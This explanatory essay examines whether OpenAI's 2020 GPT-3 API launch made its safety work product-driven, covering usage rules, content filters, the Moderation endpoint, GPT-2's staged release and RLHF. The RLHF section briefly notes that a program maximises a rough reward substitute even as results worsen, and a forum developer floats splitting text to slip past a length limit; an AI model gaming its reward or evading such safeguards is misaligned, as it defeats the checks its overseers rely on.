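# Did the 2020 GPT-3 API Launch Make Safety Work at OpenAI Product-Driven?

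## OpenAI, the GPT-3 API and the claim about 2020

OpenAI is an American artificial intelligence company that began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research lab. On 11 June 2020 it launched its first commercial product, an application programming interface (API) through which outside developers could send text to its language model GPT-3 and receive text back. The product came with usage rules, reviews of developers' applications, monitoring for misuse and filters for harmful text. Six months later a group of senior researchers left and went on to found a rival, Anthropic. One reading of these events, called here the dividing-line claim, is that product demand began to drive safety work at OpenAI in June 2020.

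If OpenAI's researchers were studying misuse, or training models on human judgments, years before the company had anything to sell, commercial demand cannot explain how that work began. It may still explain why the work later grew, or which parts got staff and money. If the work began only with the product, there is more reason to expect safety work to follow commercial demand, and to be limited in areas where no product has yet run into trouble.

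OpenAI and Miles Brundage, its former head of policy research, disagree about when the company began learning from its releases. *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI's statement of principles from early 2025, contrasts the company's caution over GPT-2, the 2019 predecessor of GPT-3, with its later practice of releasing systems and learning from their use. In *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, Nolan (2025) reports Brundage's objection that OpenAI released GPT-2 in steps and shared lessons at each one, so the practice already existed in 2019. Their dispute is about what OpenAI's staff believed about the pace of AI progress and has little to do with sales. It still matters to whether 2020 was a dividing line, because if Brundage is right, OpenAI was learning about safety from its releases before it had any customers.

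### A research lab with something to sell

At the start of 2020, OpenAI planned to sell software but had none on the market. It had formed a for-profit arm the year before because, as its chief executive Sam Altman told Vanian (2020) in *Buzzy research lab OpenAI debuts first product*, large AI projects ran up enormous computing bills. Around the same time, Microsoft invested $1 billion and became OpenAI's preferred partner for bringing its technology to market. The nonprofit's board kept ultimate authority over the whole structure. OpenAI's commercial plans were therefore about a year older than its first commercial product, which makes it hard to treat June 2020 as a clean break.

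Greg Brockman, a co-founder, later recalled on the podcast Cheeky Pint that OpenAI had GPT-3 and needed a product to keep raising money. Brockman said the team wrote down about a hundred ideas. A medical product, for example, would have meant hiring doctors, selling to hospitals, and giving up on generality, which was the point of the research. Then someone suggested an API, so that other people could work out what the model was good for.

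A language model is a program that predicts the next word in a text, and it writes by doing this repeatedly. Its developers train it on a very large body of writing, adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, to improve its predictions. GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in May 2020, has 175 billion parameters. Users could give it a task in ordinary English, often by showing it a few worked examples. In *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), OpenAI acknowledged that it had trained GPT-3 to predict Internet text rather than to do safely what a user wants, and that the model could produce false or toxic passages.

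When a lab publishes a model's parameters online, anyone with the hardware can run or alter the model, and the lab cannot recall it. In Tech Brew's *On OpenAI’s 5th birthday, we chatted with co-founder Greg Brockman* (2020), Brockman said, "There’s no undo button for open source." An API keeps the model on machines that the lab controls. Every request passes through those machines, so the lab can monitor how developers use the model, block some uses and cut off a developer's access.

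In its launch post, OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for choosing an API over publication. Revenue would help pay for research, safety and policy work; the models were too large and costly for most organisations to run; and the company could respond to misuse more easily. OpenAI revised parts of that post in September 2020, but VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches an API to commercialize its research* quoted the misuse argument on launch day, so it was not added in the revision. OpenAI had both commercial and safety reasons to choose an API, which makes it hard to tell afterwards which of them determined the decision.

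"Selling" also only partly describes what OpenAI did in June 2020, when it opened a private beta, a trial for selected users, and charged nothing for the first two months. Tech Monitor (2020) reported that prices would take effect on 1 October, with a plan at $100 a month for two million tokens (fragments of words), or roughly 3,000 pages of text. OpenAI told the same outlet that it had no schedule for general availability while it evaluated how its models performed in the real world. But commercial work had begun well before the launch. Reddit, the study-aid company Quizlet and several others had piloted the API, and in *Fireside Chat with Peter Welinder* (Karayev, 2023), OpenAI's product head recalled that the team demonstrated it to hundreds of companies and found ten launch partners.

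On 22 September 2020, OpenAI (2020) announced a further commercial route for GPT-3, a licence for Microsoft to use the model in its own products and services. Microsoft (2020) called the licence exclusive the same day, though developers kept their access to the model through the API. According to Vice's *OpenAI Exclusively Licensed Its Language-Generating Software to Microsoft*, Microsoft gained access to GPT-3's code, which OpenAI had never shared publicly. The licence complicates the dividing-line claim because, at least on the public record, a commercial deal did not by itself bring the API's safeguards with it. OpenAI could inspect an application on the API and switch it off, but neither company's announcement described any such control over what Microsoft would build.

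### Three kinds of safety work

"Safety work" covers activities that may well have begun at different times. One is misuse control, which consists of rules, reviews, monitoring and filters meant to stop people from using a model for harm such as spam or harassment. It is obviously connected with sales. OpenAI (2021) said that progress with safeguards allowed it to remove the API's waiting list in November 2021 and so admit more developers.

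Alignment research aims to make models do what people intend, including models more capable than today's. OpenAI's work on it includes *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, a 2017 paper by Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and colleagues, and the technique that grew from it, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF trains a model on people's judgments of which of its outputs is better. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes applying RLHF to GPT-3. The resulting models, called InstructGPT, became the API's default in January 2022, more than four years after the 2017 paper. OpenAI called this the first application of its alignment research to its product.

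Other research covers bias and social effects, such as whether a model's text demeans some groups of people or how cheap machine-written text might change public debate. Brockman told Tech Brew in December 2020 that bias had been a topic of conversation at OpenAI "since GPT-2 and earlier". Conversations are weaker evidence than a research programme, but these predate the API.

In its 2025 statement, OpenAI similarly divided the possible failures of AI into human misuse, misaligned AI and societal disruption. The match is loose because a biased answer could count as misalignment or as a social harm. OpenAI also seems to have staffed these activities separately. Jacob Hilton, then an OpenAI employee, estimated in *Common misconceptions about OpenAI* (2022) that about 30 researchers worked on alignment and 15 on policy, compared with 100 on making models more capable. Hilton divided alignment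 into a practical part, for the models OpenAI had deployed, and a "scalable" part, for future models too capable for people to supervise directly. A product could easily drive the practical part without affecting the scalable part.

Progress in one kind of safety work can create problems for another. OpenAI warned that models trained to follow instructions may be easier to misuse, because they also follow harmful instructions. Assigning a single date to all "safety work" would obscure such conflicts.

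### Product-driven and customer-demanded work

Safety work is product-driven if a company does it because it is selling a product or is about to sell one, regardless of who asks for it. Customer demand, meaning paying users' wish for a safer or better-behaved model, is one possible cause of such work. For example, OpenAI's ban on using the API for spam is product-driven, since without the API OpenAI would have no access to withdraw, but a developer who wanted to send spam is unlikely to have requested it. Fear of bad publicity or the staff's convictions could have led to the same ban.

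A safeguard can also be useful to customers. *New and improved content moderation tooling* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) announced the Moderation endpoint, a free service for API developers that detects sexual, hateful or violent text and text that promotes self-harm. One customer, Inworld, used it to keep its virtual characters suitable for their audiences. This example doesn't show whether Inworld or anyone else had asked OpenAI to build the tool.

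Safety goals can also drive product decisions. Hilton believed that OpenAI deployed models both to earn revenue and to learn about safety, and the company gave similar reasons when it launched the API. To the extent that this is true, OpenAI released a product partly to support its safety work, and "product-driven" describes the influence in only one direction.

### Timeline, 2017 to 2022

The relevant period runs from the 2017 human-feedback paper to ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI launched as a "research preview" (OpenAI, *Introducing ChatGPT Plus*, 2023).

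| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2017 | Christiano, Leike and colleagues publish *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* |
| February 2019 | OpenAI announces GPT-2 and withholds the full model, citing misuse |
| 2019 | OpenAI forms a for-profit arm; Microsoft invests $1 billion |
| November 2019 | OpenAI publishes the full GPT-2 |
| May 2020 | OpenAI introduces GPT-3 |
| 11 June 2020 | OpenAI opens the API in a private beta |
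| 22 September 2020 | OpenAI licenses GPT-3 to Microsoft |
| 1 October 2020 | Prices for the API take effect, according to Tech Monitor |
| 29 December 2020 | OpenAI (2020) announces the departure of Dario Amodei, its vice president of research, who is planning a new project with a handful of colleagues |
| January 2021 | OpenAI deploys an early version of InstructGPT on the API |
| 18 November 2021 | OpenAI removes the API's waiting list |
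| 27 January 2022 | OpenAI makes InstructGPT the API's default |
| 10 August 2022 | Markov and colleagues announce the Moderation endpoint |
| November 2022 | OpenAI launches ChatGPT |

### Four tests

The claim that 2020 was a dividing line can be tested first by asking whether a given piece of safety work began after the product, but dates alone will not settle it, because a company can prepare safeguards for a product before launching it. Work from 2017 was not product-driven, since it predates both the API and OpenAI's for-profit arm. Work from the spring of 2020, when OpenAI was showing the API to prospective customers, would count as product-driven even though the API had not yet launched. Work from 2019 is harder to classify, because OpenAI had investors and commercial plans by then but nothing on sale.

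Where the dates are unclear, the content of safety work can help show whether a product prompted it. Some safety work addresses harms that arise only when a product is deployed. For example, asking developers who will use their applications makes sense only once there are developers with applications. Bias in a model's output, by contrast, can be measured in the laboratory. Many cases fall between these two. People could use a published model to spread disinformation just as they could use a commercial one, so a study of disinformation may or may not have been prompted by a product.

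Another question is whether customers, OpenAI's managers, its researchers or outside critics asked for the work. Most of the evidence comes from announcements by OpenAI, which has good reason to present its safeguards as its own idea. Hilton defended OpenAI on several points in a 2022 post, but added a note in March 2026 saying that many of the post's claims no longer held and that the company and its leadership had "a strong tendency to make misleading statements designed to obscure the truth". Any statements made at the time by people with no stake in the product deserve more weight.

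The counterfactual test, whether OpenAI would have done the safety work without the API, matters most and is the hardest to apply. The closest available comparisons are OpenAI's conduct before it had a product and the conduct of the researchers who left to found Anthropic. Both are rough, because the models and the people changed along with the commercial setting.

The tests can also lead to different conclusions about the same work. RLHF is older than the API, so its timing counts against the dividing-line claim. But OpenAI trained InstructGPT using prompts that customers had typed into the API, which it could not have collected without a product.

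## The case for 2020: selling access created a new kind of safety work

In March 2022, after almost two years of running the API, OpenAI wrote in *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* that deployment had taught it about safety and misuse "far more than would have been possible through research alone". In effect, OpenAI was describing the launch as a dividing line in its safety work. Before June 2020, its researchers could forecast how people might abuse a language model. Once outsiders were using GPT-3, staff had to vet developers, monitor traffic and close accounts, and they found some kinds of abuse they had not expected.

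Miles Brundage, the first of the post's eight authors, later objected that OpenAI was already learning from its releases in 2019. That doesn't contradict the post, since OpenAI may have learned something from GPT-2 and much more from the API. But a company's statement that it learned from its own product is weak evidence. The controls that came with the API are better evidence, because we can ask whether OpenAI would have needed each one without a product.

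### From the waitlist to termination

A developer who wanted GPT-3 in the summer of 2020 had to request access and wait. OpenAI said it had vetted each user of the private beta individually. Researchers could apply through a separate academic programme, where OpenAI gave priority to work on fairness and representation. That programme had tens of thousands of applicants by September.

Developers who got access had to follow OpenAI's use-case guidelines. OpenAI almost always approved some kinds of application, considered others case by case and refused the rest. The changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) goes back to 26 February 2021, when the company clarified that it did not allow generators of tweets or Instagram posts. Two weeks later it added detailed requirements for the case-by-case group. In November 2021 it added rules about the text itself, prohibiting nine categories, including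 hate, malware, political campaigning and adult material. OpenAI explained that it banned adult content because its system could not reliably tell harmful uses from acceptable ones, which meant that a weakness in its filters limited what its customers could sell.

Developers could build a prototype on their own but needed OpenAI's approval to launch it. According to Packt's *Going live*, part of a handbook for GPT-3 developers, OpenAI counted an application as live once it served more than five people, colleagues included. Anyone who launched without approval could lose access immediately, and possibly permanently.

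In this production review, OpenAI considered whether it supported the use, how open-ended and risky the application was, how the developer would handle misuse, and who the end users were. On a later version of the form, OpenAI asked for a video of the application handling several inputs, including at least one that was irrelevant or inappropriate. Developers also had to state their input and output limits and describe precautions such as filters, human checks and monitoring. OpenAI typically replied within two business days, which suggests a quick screening more than an audit. In the forum thread *Successful Pre-launch Review Request examples?*, someone answering for OpenAI confirmed that the review was mainly about safety, not how original or compelling an idea was.

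OpenAI called an application "open-ended" if people could easily use it to generate large amounts of text from their own prompts. A text box that passes any prompt to GPT-3 gives users nearly the same access as the API itself, while a tool that finds the right passage in a company's help pages is of little use to a spammer. Developers could make an application less open-ended by having a person check its output, restricting who could use it, or limiting it to one topic.

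The guidelines set specific limits to address this concern. For example, OpenAI sometimes approved summarisers if they accepted no more than a paragraph (150 tokens) and used the content filter. The developer who quoted this rule in *Confused with the use case guideline* thought an application might pass if it split a 600-token text into four pieces and sent each separately.

OpenAI required chatbots to have a clear business purpose or other clear value to users. In the thread *Understanding the Guidelines for Chatbots*, a reply on OpenAI's behalf listed the dangers, including wrong answers in a medical emergency and encouragement of self-harm. The developer who had started the thread complained that a rule change had disallowed their application halfway through development. Another post argued that such dangers hardly applied to a character in a game, and that OpenAI had banned "non-platonic"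 conversation to avoid bad publicity. Even if that is true, the ban was product-driven, because the publicity would have come from a product OpenAI was selling.

OpenAI also set a token quota, which capped how much text an application could generate, and rate limits, which capped how fast it could do so. It intended the rate limits to curb spam and misleading content. As OpenAI later noted, the limits also helped customers control their spending, which mattered when a million tokens from davinci, the largest version of GPT-3, cost about $60.

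The content filter checked the API's output. After launch, OpenAI monitored applications for signs of misuse and attacked them itself to find weaknesses. If it found abuse, it could end the developer's access. OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021) reports that in March 2021 more than 300 applications and tens of thousands of developers were using the API, which generated an average of 4.5 billion words a day. Someone reading 250 words a minute would need about 300,000 hours to read a single day's output, so OpenAI could not have monitored the API without automated help.

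Nearly all of these controls are needed only when a model has outside users, which is good evidence for the claim that 2020 was a dividing line. But OpenAI needed them because it was giving strangers access, and selling was only one reason to do that. It vetted people even while the beta was free, and any lab that gave away access to a hosted model would attract spammers too. The beta still counts as product-driven, because OpenAI was about to start charging for it.

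### How the misuse rules grew in three months

OpenAI revised its published answer about misuse on 18 September 2020. A blogger's 31 July copy of the launch post has the earlier text and no revision notice, so it probably preserves the June wording.

| | Copy of 31 July 2020 | Version of 18 September 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Who had access | Users whom OpenAI had individually vetted | Approved customers with approved uses |
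| Check before launch | None mentioned | Mandatory production review |
| Grounds for termination | Uses that cause physical or mental harm | Uses that cause, or are intended to cause, physical, emotional or psychological harm; applications with too few guardrails against misuse by end users |
| Usage guidelines | In development with users | Developed |

The list of forbidden activities hardly changed. Both versions prohibited harassment, intentional deception, radicalisation, spam and astroturfing (faking grassroots support). A researcher could have predicted these abuses without selling anything, and OpenAI had worried about several of them in its work on GPT-2.

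OpenAI expanded its enforcement. The July rule covered harm that an application caused. By September, OpenAI also held customers responsible for what their users might do, and it could end a customer's access over a missing precaution before anyone was harmed.

OpenAI wrote in the July text that it expected to expand and refine its categories as it gained experience with the API, so the company itself tied the rules to running the product. The timing also suggests a link with sales, since prices were to take effect on 1 October, 13 days after the update. But published rules are only a rough guide to practice. OpenAI may have been reviewing applications before it described the process, and it did not identify any incident that led to the changes.

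### The content filter and its cut-off

The first content filter was a language model. A developer sent it text, and it returned 0 for safe, 1 for sensitive or 2 for unsafe. Label 2 covered profanity, hateful language, sexual material and text that portrayed groups of people in a harmful way. A reply in the forum thread *Other languages and unsafe completions* quoted the documentation, which advised developers generally not to show users any text with label 2.

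The filter also returned a log-probability for each likely label, which is the natural logarithm of the probability it gave that label. OpenAI set a cut-off of −0.355 for label 2, equivalent to a probability of about 70%. If label 2 fell below the cut-off, the developer was to use whichever of labels 0 and 1 was more probable. The cut-off and the rule both appear in code that developers took from OpenAI's documentation, including a translation into another programming language in *Content-Filter JS code*.

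In *Content filter and logprobs labelling a bunch of animal names*, a developer reported the filter's result for a list in which GPT-3 had produced "bee", "mouse", "duck" and so on before drifting into a remark about Japanese. The filter returned label 2 with a log-probability of −0.35437, or a probability of 70.16%. This was just above the cut-off of 70.12%, so the list counted as unsafe. At −0.4, or 67%, the developer would have dropped label 2 and used 0 or 1.

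The first person to reply in the thread got the rule backwards and told the developer that the list was "good to go". Another participant eventually corrected the mistake. A developer who followed the reversed rule would have shown users a text when the filter labeled it unsafe with the most confidence. Such mistakes were easy to make because each developer had to program the safeguard separately.

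OpenAI said in March 2021 that it had set the filter to err on the side of caution, which meant more false alarms. The cut-off alone doesn't look cautious, because it let through text that the filter rated 65% likely to be unsafe. The caution presumably came from the scores, which could be high even for a list of farm animals. Other languages also caused problems. The Romanian developer who started the thread about languages had received a warning for harmless text, and pointed out that the Romanian word for "how" is spelled like an English obscenity.

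### The Moderation endpoint

OpenAI's documentation later advised developers to move from this filter to the Moderation endpoint, which the company launched in August 2022. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI built the endpoint's classifier, which gave each text eight scores. Five were for sexual content, hateful content, violence, self-harm and harassment, although OpenAI left harassment out of the first public version because it needed more work. The other three were for severe cases: sexual content involving minors, hateful content with threats or calls for violence, and extremely graphic violence. The categories took context into account, so sex education and hate speech quoted for commentary did not count as undesired.

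The training data came from public datasets, text that GPT-3 was prompted to write, and text that customers sent through the API. Very little of the customers' text was harmful. In a random sample, only 3.4% of texts had any undesired label, and 0.09% had the label for self-harm, so annotators working through random text would have spent most of their time on harmless material.

Markov and colleagues therefore used active learning. They masked personal information in a large batch of customers' text and scored the text with their latest classifier. Annotators then labeled a mix of random texts, high-scoring texts and texts scoring near 0.5, where the classifier was least sure. The team retrained the classifier on the new labels and repeated the process. About 40% of the texts chosen this way had at least one undesired label.

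The team also measured how much the customers' text helped. They trained one classifier on about 90,000 public examples, a second on those plus 69,000 synthetic ones, and a third on all of these plus 60,000 labelled texts from the API. They then tested all three on API traffic. The scores below are areas under the precision-recall curve. A score is higher when a classifier catches more undesired text and flags less harmless text, and a perfect classifier scores 1.

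| Category | Public data | With synthetic data added | With API data added as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 0.698 | 0.726 | 0.943 |
| Hateful | 0.417 | 0.551 | 0.843 |
| Violence | 0.490 | 0.532 | 0.640 |
| Harassment | 0.258 | 0.326 | 0.453 |
| Self-harm | 0.063 | 0.086 | 0.621 |

This is the best quantitative support for OpenAI's claim that it learned things from deployment that it could not have learned from research. More data alone does not explain the gains, since the synthetic examples outnumbered the API texts and helped much less. But the test favoured the API texts because it used the same kind of traffic. The experiment shows that OpenAI needed customer data to police how customers used the API, but not that the data would help with safety problems outside the product.

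OpenAI's new classifier was good but not consistently better than existing ones. Markov and colleagues compared it with Perspective, a widely used tool from Google's Jigsaw unit for detecting abusive comments. On OpenAI's own public test set, it scored 0.797 for hateful text, against 0.691 for Perspective. On Jigsaw's data, Perspective did better in four of five categories, including insults, where it scored 0.881 to 0.855. OpenAI's classifier scored higher on two outside sets of hate speech, by 0.647 to 0.596 and by 0.905 to 0.875. Each tool tended to do best on text labelled according to its own definitions.

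It also had some of the faults of the earlier filter. One version rated the phrase "black women." as hateful with high confidence. The team used synthetic sentences that applied the same insults to people and to objects. This reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. Only about 5% of the training examples were in languages other than English.

The product also created safety work for people outside OpenAI. To label the data, OpenAI hired outside annotators through vendors that the paper does not name. Some annotators had to read graphic accounts of violence and self-harm. According to Markov and colleagues, counsellors vetted the annotators beforehand, the vendors offered them mental health support, and the annotators could withdraw at any time. OpenAI's auditors checked samples of their work.

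### What OpenAI learned about misuse

OpenAI's first guidelines and detection tools reflected the misuses its researchers had expected, such as misleading political content. In its work on malicious uses of AI in 2018 and on GPT-2 in 2019, OpenAI had paid particular attention to influence operations, which are organised attempts to sway public opinion by deception. By March 2022, it had stopped "hundreds of actors" from misusing GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes. The two examples it gave, spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies, had both been less prominent than influence operations in its early risk assessments.

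Outside researchers had concentrated on similar dangers. VentureBeat reported in November 2021 that a group at the Middlebury Institute had found GPT-3 could write text that could radicalise people, and that a Georgetown University group had used it to write misinformation. Such studies can show that a model can do something harmful, but not how many people will try it or what else they will try instead. A lab with real users has an advantage in learning this.

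For example, OpenAI first capped output length because people running earlier influence operations had written long misleading texts by hand. It then let a small number of customers generate longer texts in a pilot, and saw that the limits had little effect on policy violations. It came to believe that short posts amplifying misleading content might be the greater risk.

OpenAI had based a rule on a forecast, and a pilot with customers showed that the rule did little. But OpenAI published no figures from the pilot, and the customers it picked may have been less likely than others to break the rules.

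In the post, OpenAI also admitted that it had filtered toxic text from GPT-3's training data less aggressively than it might have, because it had at first seen the model as "an internal research artifact rather than a production system". It put more effort into removing such material for later models, partly with classifiers it had developed to detect violations of its content policy. The admission is evidence about whether OpenAI would have done the same safety work without a product, since it did less while it thought of the model as research. It is also more credible than OpenAI's praise for deployment, because it reflects poorly on the company.

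OpenAI's other findings are harder to assess. "Hundreds of actors" is small compared with tens of thousands of developers, but the post has no breakdown by type of abuse and no estimate of how much went undetected. Medical spam may have been more common than propaganda or just easier to spot, since people who run influence operations try to look like ordinary users. OpenAI wrote that it was exploring ways to share statistics on safety incidents that year, but did not promise to. A year later, a spokesperson quoted in TechCrunch's *OpenAI will no longer use customer data to train its models* said that "the overwhelming majority of apps" had been approved, but gave no percentage.

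### The end of production review and the controls of 2026

In June 2022, OpenAI and two competitors, Cohere and AI21 Labs, published a joint statement on how to release language models responsibly. The statement, *Best practices for deploying language models* (2022), lists approving applications before they go into production among the measures a provider might use, alongside rate limits, filters and monitoring. Less than five months later, OpenAI stopped making developers wait for approval.

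According to OpenAI's changelog, from 25 October 2022 developers could launch an application as soon as they submitted a registration form, without waiting for review, provided that they followed OpenAI's policies and supplied an identifier for each end user. OpenAI dropped the registration requirement on 9 November. It didn't publicly announce the end of review until March 2023, when *Introducing ChatGPT and Whisper APIs* listed it among changes made in response to customers' feedback, which explains why the press reported it then as news.

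OpenAI credited better automated monitoring, and its spokesperson told TechCrunch that the company had moved from vetting ideas in advance to finding problematic applications through their traffic. TechCrunch pointed out that automation would also let OpenAI admit more applications, at a time when it was under pressure to turn a profit. Both explanations are plausible, since a review that rejects few applicants may not be worth much staff time and also delays sales. The change complicates the dividing-line claim because it implies that commercial demand can end safety work as well as start it.

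Most of the other controls still exist in November 2026, some in weaker form, but the general waitlist is gone. OpenAI still prohibits spam and political campaigning, monitors use and withdraws access, though customers can appeal. It also still sets usage limits, but they rise automatically as a customer's usage grows, according to OpenAI's *Production best practices*.

Many of the old conditions for approval have become advice. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends the free Moderation endpoint, human review, user logins and limits on input and output. End-user identifiers, which in October 2022 were a condition of launching an application, are now optional. Human review is still compulsory when an application automates high-stakes actions in areas such as medicine, housing or employment. OpenAI also runs its own safeguards, among which it lists safety classifiers, cybersecurity checks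 and monitoring for misaligned behaviour. It automatically checks text in the Playground, its web page for trying out models, though *Why are Playground outputs misclassified as unsafe?* acknowledges that false alarms still occur.

OpenAI still requires advance approval in a few higher-risk cases. Its *Changelog* for developers describes separate approval for models trained for cybersecurity work, such as GPT-5.6 Cyber. Under the rules that took effect on 20 November 2026, customers also need permission for uses in national security, intelligence and law enforcement. Companies need permission, too, if their services give other people direct access to OpenAI's models. These services are much like the open-ended applications that worried OpenAI's reviewers in 2020.

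## The case for an earlier date: misuse studies and human feedback before the API

In 2019, when it had no products on sale, OpenAI was already deciding who could use its best language model and for what. Outside researchers who wanted the larger versions of GPT-2 before their public release had to sign an agreement that limited them to approved uses and that OpenAI could end on 30 days' notice. Some of the API's controls therefore had a precedent on a much smaller scale.

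OpenAI had also been training models on human judgments since 2017, two years before it formed a for-profit arm. If this research and the misuse studies led to the safeguards and better-behaved models of the API years, OpenAI's safety work began at least three years before it had customers.

### Misuse research in 2018

In February 2017, specialists in AI safety, drones, cybersecurity and counterterrorism met at the University of Oxford to discuss how people might use AI to do harm. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) set out the results a year later. Three of the 26 authors, including Dario Amodei, worked at OpenAI. Miles Brundage, then at Oxford, joined OpenAI later.

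The group looked at AI threats that already existed or seemed plausible within five years, such as automated disinformation. It urged researchers to let the danger of misuse influence what they worked on. It also suggested exploring alternatives to open publication, including pre-publication risk assessments and "central access licensing models". The latter phrase seems to describe licensing a system to users while its owner keeps control of it, much as OpenAI later did with GPT-3.

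This is only modest evidence about OpenAI, since most of the authors worked elsewhere. But some people at the company had put their names to the idea of restricted access more than two years before OpenAI had a product.

### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI had to act on such concerns in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2. It had trained four versions of the model and expected the larger ones to write more coherent text, which would make them more useful for fake news, impersonation by email and abusive posts. It therefore published the smallest version first and the others over the next nine months.

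| Month (2019) | Version released | Published alongside it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | A paper and blog post on GPT-2 |
| May | 355 million | Sample text from all four versions and a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | A first report on social impacts |
| November | 1.5 billion | A better detector and an updated report |

Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) report in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that OpenAI gave four universities early access to the larger versions of GPT-2 between the stages of its release. OpenAI either gave them the model or let them generate text through a secure interface. Cornell studied whether people believed machine-written news, and the Middlebury Institute studied how extremists might use the model. The University of Oregon worked on tests for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin worked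 on detecting text from GPT-2 after further training.

The agreement barred these partners from using GPT-2 commercially or passing it on. They had to report on their research every four weeks and send OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it to a publisher. OpenAI could block publication only on safety grounds. Negotiating each agreement took a lot of work, so Solaiman and colleagues suggested that a lab could vet participants once and then give them several models on the same terms.

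In the Cornell study, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain had GPT-2 continue a real *New York Times* article, picked the most readable results and asked people whether they were credible. Articles from the 355-million-parameter version scored about 66%, while those from the two larger versions scored around 75%, about the same as the genuine article. In a follow-up, Kreps and McCain selected the articles automatically, which is closer to how a spammer would work. Going from 774 million to 1.5 billion parameters made less difference than going from 355 million to 774 million. This was useful to know in the autumn of 2019, when OpenAI had already released the 774-million version and was deciding whether to release the largest one.

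The Middlebury researchers collected white-supremacist, jihadist, anarchist and Marxist-Leninist writings and trained a separate copy of GPT-2 on each set. They gave every copy the same opening, "The greatest danger facing the world today is", and compared the vocabulary and topics of their output. Each copy's output mostly matched the ideology of its training text, although the white-supremacist copy produced a passage attacking Christianity, apparently because a manifesto in its training text had quoted that view to refute it. GROVER, an existing detector of machine-written text, caught far less of this output than of ordinary GPT-2 output.

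OpenAI also built its own detectors. A simple one from May identified text from the smallest version 88% of the time and text from the largest 74% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. The November detector reached about 95% on the largest version. Even at that accuracy, most of the posts it flagged could be false alarms if machine-written text were rare. If 100 of 10,000 posts on a website were machine-written and the detector were right about 95% of each kind, it would catch 95 of the 100 but also flag 495 posts by people, or about five false alarms for each correct detection. Solaiman and colleagues advised combining detectors with other signals, such as how many accounts share an internet address.

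Meanwhile, OpenAI staff monitored forums where people had spread disinformation or organised hate movements. They saw some discussion of misusing GPT-2, mostly after press coverage, but they found few explicit plans and no sign that anyone was carrying them out on a large scale. They could not monitor state-backed groups this way. OpenAI released the full model in November, citing this minimal evidence of planned misuse, the benefits it had seen and its partners' research.

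How much the delay achieved is unclear. Forum users may have lost interest because GPT-2 was too unreliable to be worth abusing, and students at Brown University had published a similar model. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) notes that the approach was controversial but that some still recommend it. For dating the change, though, the results matter less than what OpenAI did. It studied a model's misuse, released a larger version and studied that, which supports Brundage's later objection that the company was already learning from its releases in 2019.

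### From GPT-2's risks to the API's rules

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, continued this research. By May 2020, OpenAI had been watching forums for more than a year and had found fewer experiments with misuse since GPT-2's first release, none of them successful. Professional threat analysts had seen no change in the operations of well-funded groups either. OpenAI judged that low- and mid-skilled actors posed no immediate threat, but that a more reliable model could change this. If a disinformation bot writes nonsense even 1% of the time, someone has to check its posts, which limits how many it can send.

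The researchers also measured bias. They gave GPT-3 openings such as "The detective was a" and compared the probabilities of male and female words coming next. Male words were more likely for 83% of the 388 occupations tested. The average log ratio of female to male probability was −1.11, so, if the logarithms are natural, male words were typically about three times as likely. When the researchers put "competent" before the occupation, the average fell to −2.14, or more than eight to one in favor of male words. With "incompetent", it was −1.15, almost the same as with no adjective. In other tests, GPT-3 used words such as "violent" and "terrorism" more often about Islam than about other religions.

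The paper is weaker evidence than the work on GPT-2 because of its date. OpenAI was already demonstrating the API to companies that spring, so it could have written about misuse and bias with customers in mind. But the misuse section relied on the same forum monitoring and ranking of attackers by skill as the 2019 report, which suggests OpenAI would have included something like it anyway.

Concerns and people from the earlier misuse research carried over to the API. Influence operations, a main concern of the GPT-2 studies, shaped the API's first guidelines and its limits on output length. Its forbidden uses included harassment, deception, radicalisation and spam, which had all come up in research on GPT-2 by OpenAI or its partners. The Middlebury Institute went on to test whether GPT-3 could write radicalising text. Brundage worked on the 2018 report, the GPT-2 report and OpenAI's 2022 account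 of what it had learned from the API.

Solaiman and colleagues had expected someone eventually to build "a public-facing API for producing synthetic text at scale", because it was still difficult to get convincing text from a language model without close supervision. They called such an API a substantial threat because it would help unskilled people misuse the technology. OpenAI opened its own API seven months later, with vetting and monitoring.

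However, the GPT-2 studies gave OpenAI little practice at running such controls for the public. It had negotiated with four universities, whereas the API meant reviewing applications from thousands of strangers. The earlier work can explain which dangers OpenAI looked for in 2020, but not the size of the enforcement operation it built.

### How reinforcement learning from human feedback works

The case for an earlier date is stronger for alignment research, where work on the key technique, RLHF, began with no product in prospect. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program tries different actions, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts itself to increase that number. This suits games that have a score, but nobody can write down a formula for a good summary, and a program given a rough substitute will maximise the substitute even when the summaries get worse. In RLHF, a separate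 "reward model" learns the scoring rule from people's choices.

For a language model, the process has four steps:

1. Researchers start with a model that can already write passable text, often after training it on human examples of the task.
2. The model writes two or more answers to the same prompt, and a person picks the best.
3. The reward model learns to give higher scores to the answers that people pick.
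4. The language model practises writing answers, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring ones more likely.

Researchers can then collect comparisons of the new model's answers and go through the steps again.

In step 3, the reward model gives each answer a score, r. The difference between two scores becomes a predicted probability that a person will prefer the first answer:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

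If summary A scores 3 and summary B scores 2, the gap is 1, and 1 / (1 + e^(−1)) is about 0.73, so the reward model predicts that people will prefer A about 73% of the time. A gap of 0 gives 50%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Only the gap matters, so scores of 103 and 102 would also give 73%. Chess ratings work similarly, with the difference between two players' ratings giving the chance that one beats the other.

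Training then reduces a penalty for wrong predictions, called the loss:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

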